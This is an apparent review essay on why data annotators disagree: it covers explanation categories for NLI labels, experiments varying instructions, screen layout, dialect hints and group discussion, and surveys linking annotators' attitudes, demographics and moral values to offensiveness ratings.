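Two people can give different labels for the same reason, or the same label for different reasons. To study this, researchers need a way to sort explanations. *LiTEx* (2025) provides one for NLI, with eight categories. Six cover reasons drawn from the text:

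- two expressions refer to the same thing, or to different things (coreference)
- the sentences differ in structure but not in meaning (syntactic)
- key words are related in meaning (semantic)
- the wording implies something it does not state (pragmatic)
- the premise doesn't mention the point (absence of mention)
- the two sentences conflict logically, as when someone would have to be both tall and short

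The other two categories cover everyday facts, such as fire being hot, and inferences from customs or likely causes. Two annotators who sorted 201 explanations agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86. Each of 1,002 items from an older dataset had three explanations for a single label, and in 61% of the items those explanations fell into more than one category.

In that older dataset, however, people explained labels that others had already chosen. The 61% therefore measures how many kinds of argument people can give for a label, and those who first chose it may have had none of them in mind. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by sorting the explanations in VariErr and LiveNLI (122 items), where the same person gave both the label and the reason.

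One item annotated in LiveNLI concerns an author who began a study with "hunches" about what can go wrong in managing an agency. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose "neutral" because the text gives no information on whether they were plausible. Another chose "contradiction" and explained, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Both had noticed that the premise doesn't contain this information, but they differed over how to label a hypothesis that the premise doesn't support. Under the usual definition of the task, the label should be "neutral". The second annotator might well approve the explanation again a month later, because it is true. If that person labels every unsupported hypothesis a contradiction, the habit is an annotator bias that self-review would miss but the explanation reveals.

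Hong and colleagues found that such cases are not rare. They took four annotators from each dataset and compared each pair's reasons on the same item. In VariErr, 76% of pairs gave reasons in the same category when all four annotators agreed on the label, and 56% did when the labels split two against two. In LiveNLI, the figures were 62% and 60%, so pairs were almost as likely to give the same kind of reason when the labels split as when all four agreed. The categories are broad, and some are very common, so many of these matches will be coincidences. For example, two people who both reason from custom may have different customs in mind.

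Individual annotators also had favourite kinds of reason. In LiveNLI, one relied on inferences from customs and likely causes in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether such habits are consistent enough to identify a person. They converted each of VariErr's labels and explanations into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Explanations of the same item resemble each other whoever writes them, so the researchers subtracted the part of the vector that pointed in the same direction as the item's own:

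r = e − (e · q) q

Here e is the unit vector for the label and explanation, q is the unit vector for the item, and r is what remains. A classifier trained on half the items then predicted which of the four annotators had written explanations for the other half. It was right 57% of the time from a single explanation and 96% of the time from the average of 50, where chance is 25%. In a separate check on features such as length, negation and quotation, the researchers shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times. The real differences between annotators were larger than the shuffled data would produce.

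Random error can't explain these differences, but the classifier could use anything that distinguishes one person's answers, including a preference for long sentences or for the label "neutral". A person's prose style isn't evidence of how they read the text. Chen and colleagues later trained language models to imitate each annotator, and *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) likewise uses VariErr to model individuals' reasons rather than to look for errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* takes a statistical approach to the same data, using the two rounds to estimate item difficulty and differences between annotators separately.

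### Whether the stated reason is the real one

All of this work depends on people's accounts of their own judgements, which psychologists have long questioned. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead described differences in quality that did not exist.

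Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found something similar when 50 online participants chose the better of two chatbot answers and then justified their choice. Four times per person, the page asking for the justification showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant preferred an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Justifications written after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

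Many participants probably had no strong preference to defend, and some of their justifications fit the answer they had really chosen. VariErr's annotators, by contrast, explained labels they had actually given. The experiment still weakens the inference that someone who gives a fluent reason has a settled reading. It weakens the case for self-review less, because someone who approves an explanation a month later at least finds it convincing then, whether or not it caused the original label.

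Whether a label reflects prejudice depends on what caused it. Suppose an annotator labels "You a fool for that one" offensive because the missing "are" grates, but gives the reason as "It calls someone a fool." The annotator may sincerely believe this. Peers will accept it, since someone who pictured a jeering stranger would give the same reason, and the label will pass both reviews as an interpretation. To detect the penalty for the missing "are", a researcher would have to show the same annotator "You're a fool for that one" among other items. The stated reason applies equally to both messages, so if the annotator doesn't label the second one offensive, something else lay behind the first label.

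## Changing the instructions, the context or the discussion

Showing an annotator "You're a fool for that one" to see whether the label changes is a small experiment. The researcher changes one feature of the task, keeps the rest the same, and attributes any difference in the labels to that feature. Most of the studies described so far collected labels under a single set of conditions, so researchers had to infer why annotators disagreed from the pattern of the labels or from the annotators' own accounts.

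Experiments usually compare groups of annotators. If researchers assign annotators to groups at random, each group should contain about the same mix of careless, prejudiced and well-informed people. A difference between the groups' labels that is too large to be chance must then come from what the researchers changed, such as the instructions, the screen layout, the facts annotators have about a text, or whether they can discuss it. But the difference doesn't show which labels were right, and a single change can affect errors, biases and interpretations at once.

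### Three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues tested their distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation on 60 crowdworkers in the UK, whom they randomly assigned to three groups of 20. They gave every group the same 200 tweets in the same order. The tweets came from an older hate speech dataset, and the three original annotators of each tweet had split two to one.

| Group | What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
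|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question about criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators beyond what chance would produce. Nearly three-quarters of labels matched in the descriptive and control groups, but their kappa is low because annotators used one label much more than the other. The published figures imply that the rarer label made up about a fifth of the total, so about two-thirds of labels would match by chance.

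Agreement was much higher with the detailed guidelines. Among 20 annotators, 73.9% agreement is equivalent to about three dissenting from the majority on every tweet, and 93.7% to one dissenting on about six tweets in ten and nobody on the rest. Both groups came from the same pool of workers, so the prescriptive group would presumably have disagreed as much as the descriptive group if asked for their opinions. The guidelines must therefore have changed some of the prescriptive group's labels.

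Guidelines can raise agreement without changing anyone's mind or making annotators give labels they think are false. Someone can find a tweet hateful and sincerely report that it doesn't meet the written criteria, because these are different questions. Aroyo and Welty object that guidelines make people choose labels they may not believe. That objection would apply if a developer presented the labels as the annotators' own view of what is hateful. High agreement also doesn't show that annotators applied the guidelines correctly.

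The control group's result is some evidence against the view that a task's stated purpose determines how people label. These annotators were told that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets either a protected group or its members for belonging to it. Yet they agreed with each other no more than annotators who were asked for their feelings, and the tweets that divided the two groups did not differ systematically. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators with little instruction fall back on their own views.

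If they are right, some control annotators may have been biased by the standard of their own task. Someone who counts any insult to a woman as hateful has ignored half the definition, because the insult may have had nothing to do with her being a woman. But the definition doesn't say what "abusive" means, so both groups had to interpret it on tweets that were hard to label for that reason. The agreement scores are about the same whether the cause is bias or interpretation.

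The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the gap between 0.15 and 0.78. In the prescriptive prompt, the researchers said they wanted "objective judgments" and told annotators to disregard their feelings. They left that sentence out of the control prompt, so the two groups differed in more than the length of their guidelines.

### The layout of the screen

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) measured how much the position of a question on a screen affects the labels annotators give tweets, although it has no bearing on what a tweet means. Their paper's title, *Annotation Sensitivity*, is their term for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them.

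The researchers took 3,000 tweets from the dataset that Röttger and colleagues had used and recruited 917 annotators in the United States. All the annotators read the same definitions and examples of offensive language and hate speech. They then randomly assigned each annotator to one of five screen designs and collected three labels per tweet under each design.

| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
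|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators used both labels least often when the questions shared a screen. Some may have thought that ticking "hate speech" covered offence as well, and others may have wanted to avoid an extra click. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single-screen design is the most common in practice because it takes the least effort.

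The order of the questions mattered too. When annotators went through all their tweets once for each question, they called 59.0% offensive if they were asked about offensiveness first and 54.4% if they were asked about it second. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators may have done worse work on the second pass. The evidence is weaker for the smaller gap in hate speech labels when the questions were on separate screens, 29.6% against 28.2%. Kern and colleagues report that gap as statistically significant, but by a simple calculation it is only about two standard errors. That calculation treats every label as independent, although each annotator supplied about 50. The effect was much larger in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues summarise. Annotators in that experiment called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3%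 when it came second.

Kern and colleagues suggest that these effects are noise if each tweet has one true label, but that if the labels from every design are equally valid, a researcher who changes the screen also changes the concept that the labels measure. The second account is not plausible for fatigue, but it is for some of the other effects. Someone who sees the two questions side by side might define hate speech more narrowly, by contrast with mere offence, and so read the question differently.

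The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each annotation design and tested every version on the labels from every design. If each design had produced its own consistent concept, a model should have done best on labels from the design it was trained on. The models did not, which is some evidence against this idea. However, a small, uniform shift in how readily people tick a box would be hard to detect this way.

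Annotators were randomly assigned to the five designs, so their prejudices and values should have been about the same under each and cannot explain the differences. In a study with only one design, the effect of the screen would be mixed in with the annotators' own views, and a researcher could easily mistake it for either bias or interpretation.

The preceding item can also affect a label. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for correlations between successive labels in three crowdsourced datasets. They found clear evidence that using a label makes annotators more or less likely to use it again on the next item, and that a low-quality item can raise or lower the next item's score. This fits what one annotator in the Estonian study noticed about runs of subjective texts. Each annotator in that study saw the texts in a different order. If all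 annotators see the same order, these effects may push their labels in the same direction and raise agreement.

### The same tweets labelled by language models

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, label the same 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs. The designs varied whether a model labelled the tweets one at a time or in batches of six, whether it answered the two questions separately or together (in either order), and whether it stated its confidence. They ran every combination three times.

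A model's labels agreed closely when it repeated the same design, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. A repeat test that keeps the same design can therefore overstate how stable a model's labels are. The same may be true of people, although nobody in Kern and colleagues' experiment labelled the tweets under two designs.

| | Offensive language | Hate speech |
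|---|---|---|
| Spread across five designs, human annotators | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Spread across six comparable designs, language models | 4.6 points | 5.1 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of the percentage of tweets that received the label. Reiter and colleagues left out the six designs that asked for confidence, because the human annotators did not have to state theirs. The models' labels varied more than people's did, although the models and people were not given identical designs.

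Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 points, but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points. People could have chosen the label less often to save clicks, but that can't explain the models' result. Batching raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four.

Asking models for a confidence score also changed their labels, and the share of tweets they labeled offensive rose by 2.3 percentage points. Researchers sometimes ask annotators how sure they are in order to tell firm views from guesses. If people respond as these models did, asking will change some of the labels that researchers are trying to interpret.

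### Dialect and race information

The prank message is hard to judge partly because the annotators don't know who wrote it. Sap and colleagues gave some annotators a hint about who wrote the tweets they were rating, using 1,351 tweets. One set of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw the dialect that a program had detected in it, and 81 saw the author's likely race, based on the dialect. Five workers from each set rated whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. About three-quarters of the workers were white.

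The results for tweets in African American English are below. The mean counts "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

| Question | Information | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | Tweet only | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| | Dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| | Likely race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you? | Tweet only | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
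| | Dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| | Likely race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race clearly lowered their ratings of whether it offended them. Sap and colleagues present giving this information as a way to reduce racial bias in annotation, and the result fits that account. Workers who had been rating tweets as more offensive because of the dialect may have stopped when they noticed they were doing it.

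The hints may also have given workers a fact they needed. One example in the paper is "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English can mean "I saw him yesterday". A worker who doesn't know this may take the tweet as crude or hostile. Naming the dialect helps that worker understand the sentence, so the new label is a better-informed interpretation. With the prank message, however, knowing the dialect doesn't tell a reader whether "a fool for that" is a jeer or a compliment. If its rating fell after such a hint, the more likely explanation is that workers had rated it higher because of the missing "are".

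Workers may also simply have done as they were told. Besides naming a dialect or a race, the instructions that came with the hints told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave the suffix "-ass" as an example of something considered harmless in African American English. They included sample tweets already marked as not toxic, and warned that workers whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might get fewer tasks in future. A worker could lower a rating for these reasons without understanding the tweet any differently. Sap and colleagues add that people's wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers.

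The answers to the two questions weakly suggest that workers were learning a norm, or complying with one, rather than coming to understand the tweets differently. Information about dialect lowered the "anyone" score by 0.11 but the "you" score by only about 0.04, so workers changed their view of what others might object to more than their own reactions. If they had come to understand the tweets differently, their own reactions should have softened more. But the "you" score had less room to fall, and information about race lowered it by 0.08.

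Even as a test of bias, the comparison is incomplete, because Sap and colleagues treat bias as a gap between dialects. A hint that made workers more lenient about all tweets would lower the scores in the table without closing any gap. Checking for this would require the same figures for tweets in other dialects. The paper also doesn't mention assigning workers to the three sets at random, so some of the difference may come from which workers were in each set.

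The instructions may have removed bias or supplied an interpretation, and probably did each on different tweets. To measure each effect, a researcher could tell some workers only the dialect and others only the rule about harmless words, and include messages in which only the grammar marks the dialect. A developer may not need to wait for that experiment. If labels change this much when annotators learn one likely fact about the author, labels collected without it are a poor basis for removing people's posts.

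### Discussion in groups of three

Annotators can also get new information from one another. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had crowdworkers discuss texts they had labelled differently. The crowdworkers judged whether a text was sarcastic, a task the researchers considered inherently ambiguous, and whether a text expressed a particular relation, a task for which the researchers had correct answers.

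Each worker first labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence and predicted whether others would agree. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The group members explained their labels in a text chat, took a break, and returned for another round of comments. Each person then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". They also picked the source of the disagreement from a list that included fuzzy definitions, missing context, easily missed details and personal taste.

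The procedure included several safeguards against pressure to agree. Workers used pseudonyms, did not have to reach a joint verdict, and could not see one another's revised labels until everyone had finished. Workers with few disagreements to discuss had to label extra texts instead, so nobody could save time by guessing the popular answer at the start. One source of pressure remained, because the chat displayed a summary of the votes and the dissenter could always see that the other two agreed.

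Schaekermann and colleagues found that whether a disagreement could be resolved depended on its cause, its initial strength, and the amount and quality of the discussion. When a worker points out a negative that someone overlooked, the old label was an error, and the person who chose it will probably say so. But when two people discover that they were using different definitions of sarcasm and settle on one, neither was necessarily wrong before. The number of disagreements resolved doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the reasons that workers chose from the list are more informative.

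Agreement can also come from pressure, and people's confidence doesn't show whether it did. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research by Charlan Nemeth in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous decision changed their views more often and reported more confidence in the verdict. Accuracy is a better guide where correct answers exist. Earlier crowdsourcing research by Drapeau and colleagues found that workers who exchanged reasons did better than methods that merge independent labels, and Schaekermann and colleagues' results support the view that discussion can improve accuracy. If dissenters had merely given in to the majority, discussion would have been no more accurate than a vote, so the arguments must have changed some answers on those tasks. The same check isn't possible for a question such as "Do you personally find this offensive?", which has no answer key.

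Disagreements that remain after discussion are more likely to reflect differing interpretations, because each side has heard the other's reasons. A worker who chooses "irresolvable" may be conceding that the other label is defensible, much as the ToxiREX annotators did when they classed a disagreement as subjective. But an annotator with a firm prejudice will also hold out, and a worker who is tired of arguing may choose "irresolvable" just to end the discussion.

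### Context for ambiguity, rules for disagreement

Discussion is expensive, and it may fail when annotators disagree because the text lacks context. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) therefore proposes diagnosing why annotators disagree on each item before choosing a remedy. Annotators mark a range on a scale, from the lowest rating they would accept for the item to the highest. A wide range means that the annotator is unsure, while narrow ranges in different places mean that annotators are sure and disagree.

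Let annotator i's range run from lᵢ to uᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Oᵢⱼ be the share of that range that overlaps with annotator j's. For n annotators, Chen and Zhang define two scores:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

disagreement = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [Oᵢⱼ − (uⱼ − lⱼ)]

Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. The disagreement score subtracts a range's width, uⱼ − lⱼ, because a wide range will overlap with others by chance. If two people mark 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.9, the ambiguity is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.2. If both mark 0.1 to 0.9, the ambiguity is 0.8 and the disagreement is −0.2, meaning they agree slightly more than chance would predict.

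Highly ambiguous items receive more context. When disagreement on an item is high, a small group discusses it and writes a guideline to prevent similar disagreements.

Chen and Zhang tested the remedies on 50 word pairs rated for similarity and 50 Wikipedia discussion comments rated for toxicity. The added context was an example sentence for each word and the preceding comment for each Wikipedia comment. Forty people in the discussions produced six new guidelines for word similarity and five for toxicity. Another 150 people did the ratings, with 25 for each task under each of three conditions: the original task, added context, and added guidelines.

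| Items and remedy | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ambiguity when the most ambiguous 10% got context | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement when the most disputed 10% got guidelines | 22.2% | 11.2% |

These figures measure how far the scores fell, not the share of disagreements resolved. Each also rests on only five items (10% of 50), with five ratings per item under each condition. As with the disputed Estonian texts, extreme scores would tend to fall on a second rating anyway, but each remedy serves as a partial control for the other. Guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones, so this tendency is probably not the whole explanation.

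Across all 50 items, adding context reduced ambiguity in both tasks, but average disagreement rose by 2.1% for word similarity and 3.5% for toxicity. Neither rise met Chen and Zhang's threshold for significance, though both are consistent with Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that people disagreed more when they saw a whole paragraph. Guidelines had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement across the full set. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each remedy only to the items that seemed to need it, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

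The results give some support to Khurana and colleagues' expectation that context resolves ambiguity and leaves differences of judgement in place. However, the diagnosis relies on an ambiguity score that measures how unsure each annotator feels, so it can miss ambiguity that the annotators don't notice. Suppose one person reads the prank message as a compliment and marks 0.1 to 0.3, another reads it as a jeer and marks 0.7 to 0.9, and neither thinks of the other reading. The rest of the thread would probably settle the matter, but the message would go to discussion because of these scores. Two people who differed because one disliked the dialect could mark the same ranges.

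In Chen and Zhang's method, the people who discussed the items were not the people who rated them afterwards, so pressure within a group can't explain the fall in disagreement, as it might in Schaekermann and colleagues' study. The new raters had only the written guidelines, one of which stated that antonyms, such as light and dark, are similar. People can reasonably differ on that, since the two words are opposites but both describe brightness. A rater who thinks they are dissimilar now has to rate them as similar, which lowers the disagreement score without showing that the rater was wrong.

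On the most disputed word pairs, however, raters with the guidelines marked wider ranges than raters without them. Chen and Zhang suggest that the guidelines drew attention to senses and relationships that raters had not considered. If so, some of the earlier disagreement came from raters who were sure of their answers because they had thought of only one way to compare the words.

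## Who the annotators are and what they believe

Researchers can also compare annotators who do the same task, rather than changing the task and keeping the mix of annotators the same, as experiments do. They collect labels, survey the annotators about their age, race, politics or beliefs, and check whether the labels differ with the survey answers. If they do, random error can't fully explain the disagreement, because there is no reason for accidental mistakes to vary with an annotator's politics.

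Differences in labels may be linked to a group, such as people over 60, or to an attitude, such as how harmful someone thinks hate speech is. They may also be particular to the individual, in which case an annotator's other labels will predict their next one better than any of their survey answers. Researchers can't assign race or beliefs at random, so any link between these and the labels may have a cause that the survey didn't measure.

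### Racist beliefs and ratings of racist posts

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two studies of US crowdworkers' attitudes. In the first, 641 workers (85% white, 13% Black) rated how offensive and how racist they found each of 15 posts. The researchers chose five anti-Black posts, five in African American English and five containing swearing, with no post in more than one category. The workers then completed seven attitude scales. The scale for racist beliefs came from an established questionnaire that measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

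These are the correlations between each attitude and a worker's average rating of the anti-Black posts:

| Attitude | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Belief that there is one correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
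| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

In a straight-line fit, racist beliefs account for about a third (the square of the correlation) of the variation in how racist people found these posts, which is a lot for a single survey scale. The workers' race mattered less. Black workers rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white workers rated them 3.59.

Some of the link with racist beliefs comes from the study's design. One of the posts claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, which is close to the belief the scale measures. Someone who agrees with the scale's statements probably agrees with that post too, and few people call their own opinion racist. The workers also filled in the scales after rating the posts, so they may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings.

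The evidence on posts in African American English is much weaker. Workers with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No attitude significantly predicted how offensive workers found the posts. Sap and colleagues had expected harsher ratings from white workers and from workers who believe in one correct English, but found neither. Workers who believe in one correct English did rate the swearing as more offensive (a correlation of 0.11).

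The second study covered 571 posts but had fewer raters (173). Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers rated each post. Conservatives and traditionalists rated the posts in African American English as more offensive, and the link between racist beliefs and higher ratings just missed significance. However, these posts could also contain swearing, which had offended traditionalists in the first study, so the dialect may not be the only cause.

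If readers mark down "You a fool for that one" for its missing "are", people who believe in one correct English should do so most. The study offers little support for that, though five posts are too few to rule it out. It also couldn't detect a penalty that nearly everyone applies, because if people with all kinds of beliefs took half a point off for the dialect, every average would fall without any correlation with beliefs.

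### Whether the pattern is bias

*Annotators with Attitudes* calls these patterns bias in its subtitle, and a footnote explains that the word covers both simple variation in annotations and harm to a group, such as a failure to detect anti-Black content. Leniency towards the anti-Black posts can be called bias because the researchers selected those posts for being anti-Black, so a rater who sees nothing racist in them has missed something. If a content filter learns from such labels, Black readers are harmed. For the anti-Black posts in the second study, scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

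Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, cites the same study in support of the opposite view, as an example of disagreement that better task design can't remove, because it reflects real differences in evaluation and not error. On this view, the raters were reporting how the posts struck them, as they had been asked to do. Sirotkina works on political images, with about 82,000 ratings from 5,575 American adults, and trains a classifier to predict which groups will view an image more favourably. Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, likewise warn that merging labels can hide disagreements that come from people's backgrounds and experience.

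The correlation fits both accounts because it measures how raters differ from one another, not how far they are from a correct score. Raising or lowering every rating by one point would not change the correlation.

Readers tend to judge from a scale's name whether the trait it measures biases annotators or helps them recognise racism. Altruism correlates with racism ratings at 0.44, almost as strongly as racist beliefs do, yet few people would conclude that altruists are biased towards seeing racism. These judgements may well be right, but they come from what readers already believed rather than from the data.

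The survey becomes useful once a project states its standard. A company whose rule bans posts that demean Black people can compare the labels with the rule, find that some annotators miss such posts, and use the attitude scores to learn why. A researcher who wants to know what share of Americans find a post racist must keep people with racist beliefs in the sample, because dropping them would bias the estimate. Sap and colleagues asked for perceptions and deliberately gave no definition, so the lenient raters were not biased by that standard, but they were biased if the standard is protecting Black readers.

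### Demographic differences across tasks

Researchers apply the same kind of statistics to tasks with correct answers, where a difference between groups means something different. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 1,484 people to match the US population by sex, age and race. Each person did one of four tasks, three of which allow a direct comparison of groups.

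| Task | Black compared with white annotators | Graduate degree compared with high school |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (1 to 5) | 0.29 higher | No clear difference |
| Politeness of work emails (1 to 5) | 0.13 higher | 0.14 lower |
| Reading comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.03 lower | 0.06 higher |

In the comprehension task, people highlighted the answer to a question in a passage and were scored on how well their highlighting matched an answer key. Pei and Jurgens treat the gaps on this task as differences in performance and connect them with unequal education and opportunity. They regard differences between groups on the subjective tasks as valid differences in views. The regressions have the same form in all three rows, but a gap in the third row is a difference in accuracy because that task has an answer key. However, when the researchers checked 50 questions with imperfect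 answers by hand, they found 8 on which the annotators were right and the key was wrong.

Some of the group effects may be less certain than they look. The regressions accounted for differences between texts but not between individual annotators, each of whom supplied about 50 ratings in the offensiveness task. If an age group includes three unusually strict people, the regression counts their 150 ratings as 150 independent observations of that age group. Some of the age results look like this, since people in their late fifties rated comments about the same as the youngest adults did, while people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher.

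Men and women did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the Reddit comments, and their politeness ratings differed by only 0.04 points. Biester and colleagues (2022) found no significant gender differences among annotators on four tasks. Yet in the first study by Sap and colleagues, women rated the anti-Black posts as clearly more offensive than men did. The choice of texts may explain the contrast. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) note that some studies of toxic language choose texts relevant to the groups they compare, and they expect group membership to matter more there than in a general collection. They cite Larimore and colleagues (2021), who found that white and non-white annotators differed in how they rated tweets about certain racially charged topics, and research in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic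 content more toxic than other annotators did.

Such a result still has two readings. People who have been targets of an insult may know something that lets them recognise it where other annotators miss it, or they may have a lower threshold for objecting.

### When insiders know more

The effect of annotators' knowledge is easiest to see in work with people from the community that wrote the texts. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) compared the labels that Chicago-based domain experts and graduate students gave to 1,851 tweets with images. The tweets were collected for a system meant to detect aggression and loss among gang-involved young people. Patton and colleagues conclude that reviewing such tweets requires domain expertise. In a related project, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, Frey and colleagues (2020)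 hired formerly gang-involved young people as the experts. They argue that these young people understood local language, culture and events that affect what a tweet means.

Suppose a tweet contains only a nickname and a street number. A student takes it as a threat, while someone from the neighbourhood knows that the nickname belonged to the author's friend, who died on that street. The author was mourning, so the student is wrong about a fact. It would be a mistake to count the student's label as a second perspective or to call the student prejudiced.

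Researchers can test for this by telling the outsiders the missing fact, much as some annotators in the 2019 dialect experiment were told a tweet's likely dialect. A student who lacked only that fact should change the label. A student who learns about the death and still calls the tweet aggressive has some other reason, perhaps a broad definition of aggression or a low opinion of the tweet's author.

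Insiders are more reliable on what the author meant than on where to draw the label's boundary. A person who knows the author may excuse a real threat, and people from one neighbourhood may see a rival neighbourhood's tweets quite differently. Insiders' expertise is also limited to a particular place and time, so an expert on Chicago slang may know no more than a student does about tweets from Houston.

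### Countries and moral values

In the largest of these studies, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 fluent English speakers in 21 countries and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 social media comments on a five-point scale and completed a questionnaire on six moral values, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination).

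Average ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. They were highest in the Arab countries and Latin America, at 1.19 and 1.13, and lowest in Oceania and the group of countries around China, both at 0.80. Differences in age, gender and social status did not explain the regional gaps.

Gaps between regions can be statistically clear and still explain little. A statistical model divided the variation in ratings among its sources:

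| Source | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between individuals | 39.5% |
| Differences between countries | 2.9% |
| Differences between regions | 0.7% |

Individual differences accounted for about eleven times as much of the variation in ratings as country and region together. These differences include any lasting influence on how a person rates, such as moral outlook, prejudice, understanding of English or a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale.

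Annotators' moral values explain part of the disagreement. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The care scale runs from 1 to 5, so a person at the top would rate comments about 0.56 points more offensive than a person from the same country at the bottom. For purity, the effect was 0.05 per point. Davani and colleagues emphasise that a country's average care score had no significant effect. The estimated effect was larger than the individual one, at 0.27, but it was imprecise because there were only 21 countries to compare.

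Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language that mentioned vulgar or strongly impolite wording meant to insult someone. The regional differences were smaller in that half but still significant. The remaining differences aren't necessarily bias, because the definition described only the top of the scale, and cultures may reasonably differ over what counts as strongly impolite.

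The Chinese results show how hard it is to attribute a gap to culture. Participants from China averaged below 0.6, far lower than participants from the other countries. Davani and colleagues suggest this could reflect Chinese norms or just the people they happened to recruit. More than two-thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country.

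### From group averages to individuals

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Suppose 100 people over 60 and 100 people under 30 read the prank message, and 60 older readers call it offensive but 40 younger ones do. If the age groups did not really differ, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 200 tries.

Now try to predict one person's answer. If the person is over 60, the best guess is "offensive", and it will be wrong 40% of the time. Two older people picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An older and a younger person agree 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), which is hardly less. Overall, half the readers say "offensive", so the share of the variation that age group accounts for is

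(0.6 − 0.5)² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01 / 0.25 = 4%

The age gap is real, but it accounts for only 4% of the disagreement. The rest is between annotators of the same age.

An average can also hide differences within a group. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a coarsely worded comment attacking laws on what women can do with their bodies. Both groups averaged 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. The men all chose points near the middle, while two of the women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the midpoint and one chose "very offensive". With four people in each group, this difference in spread could be due to chance.

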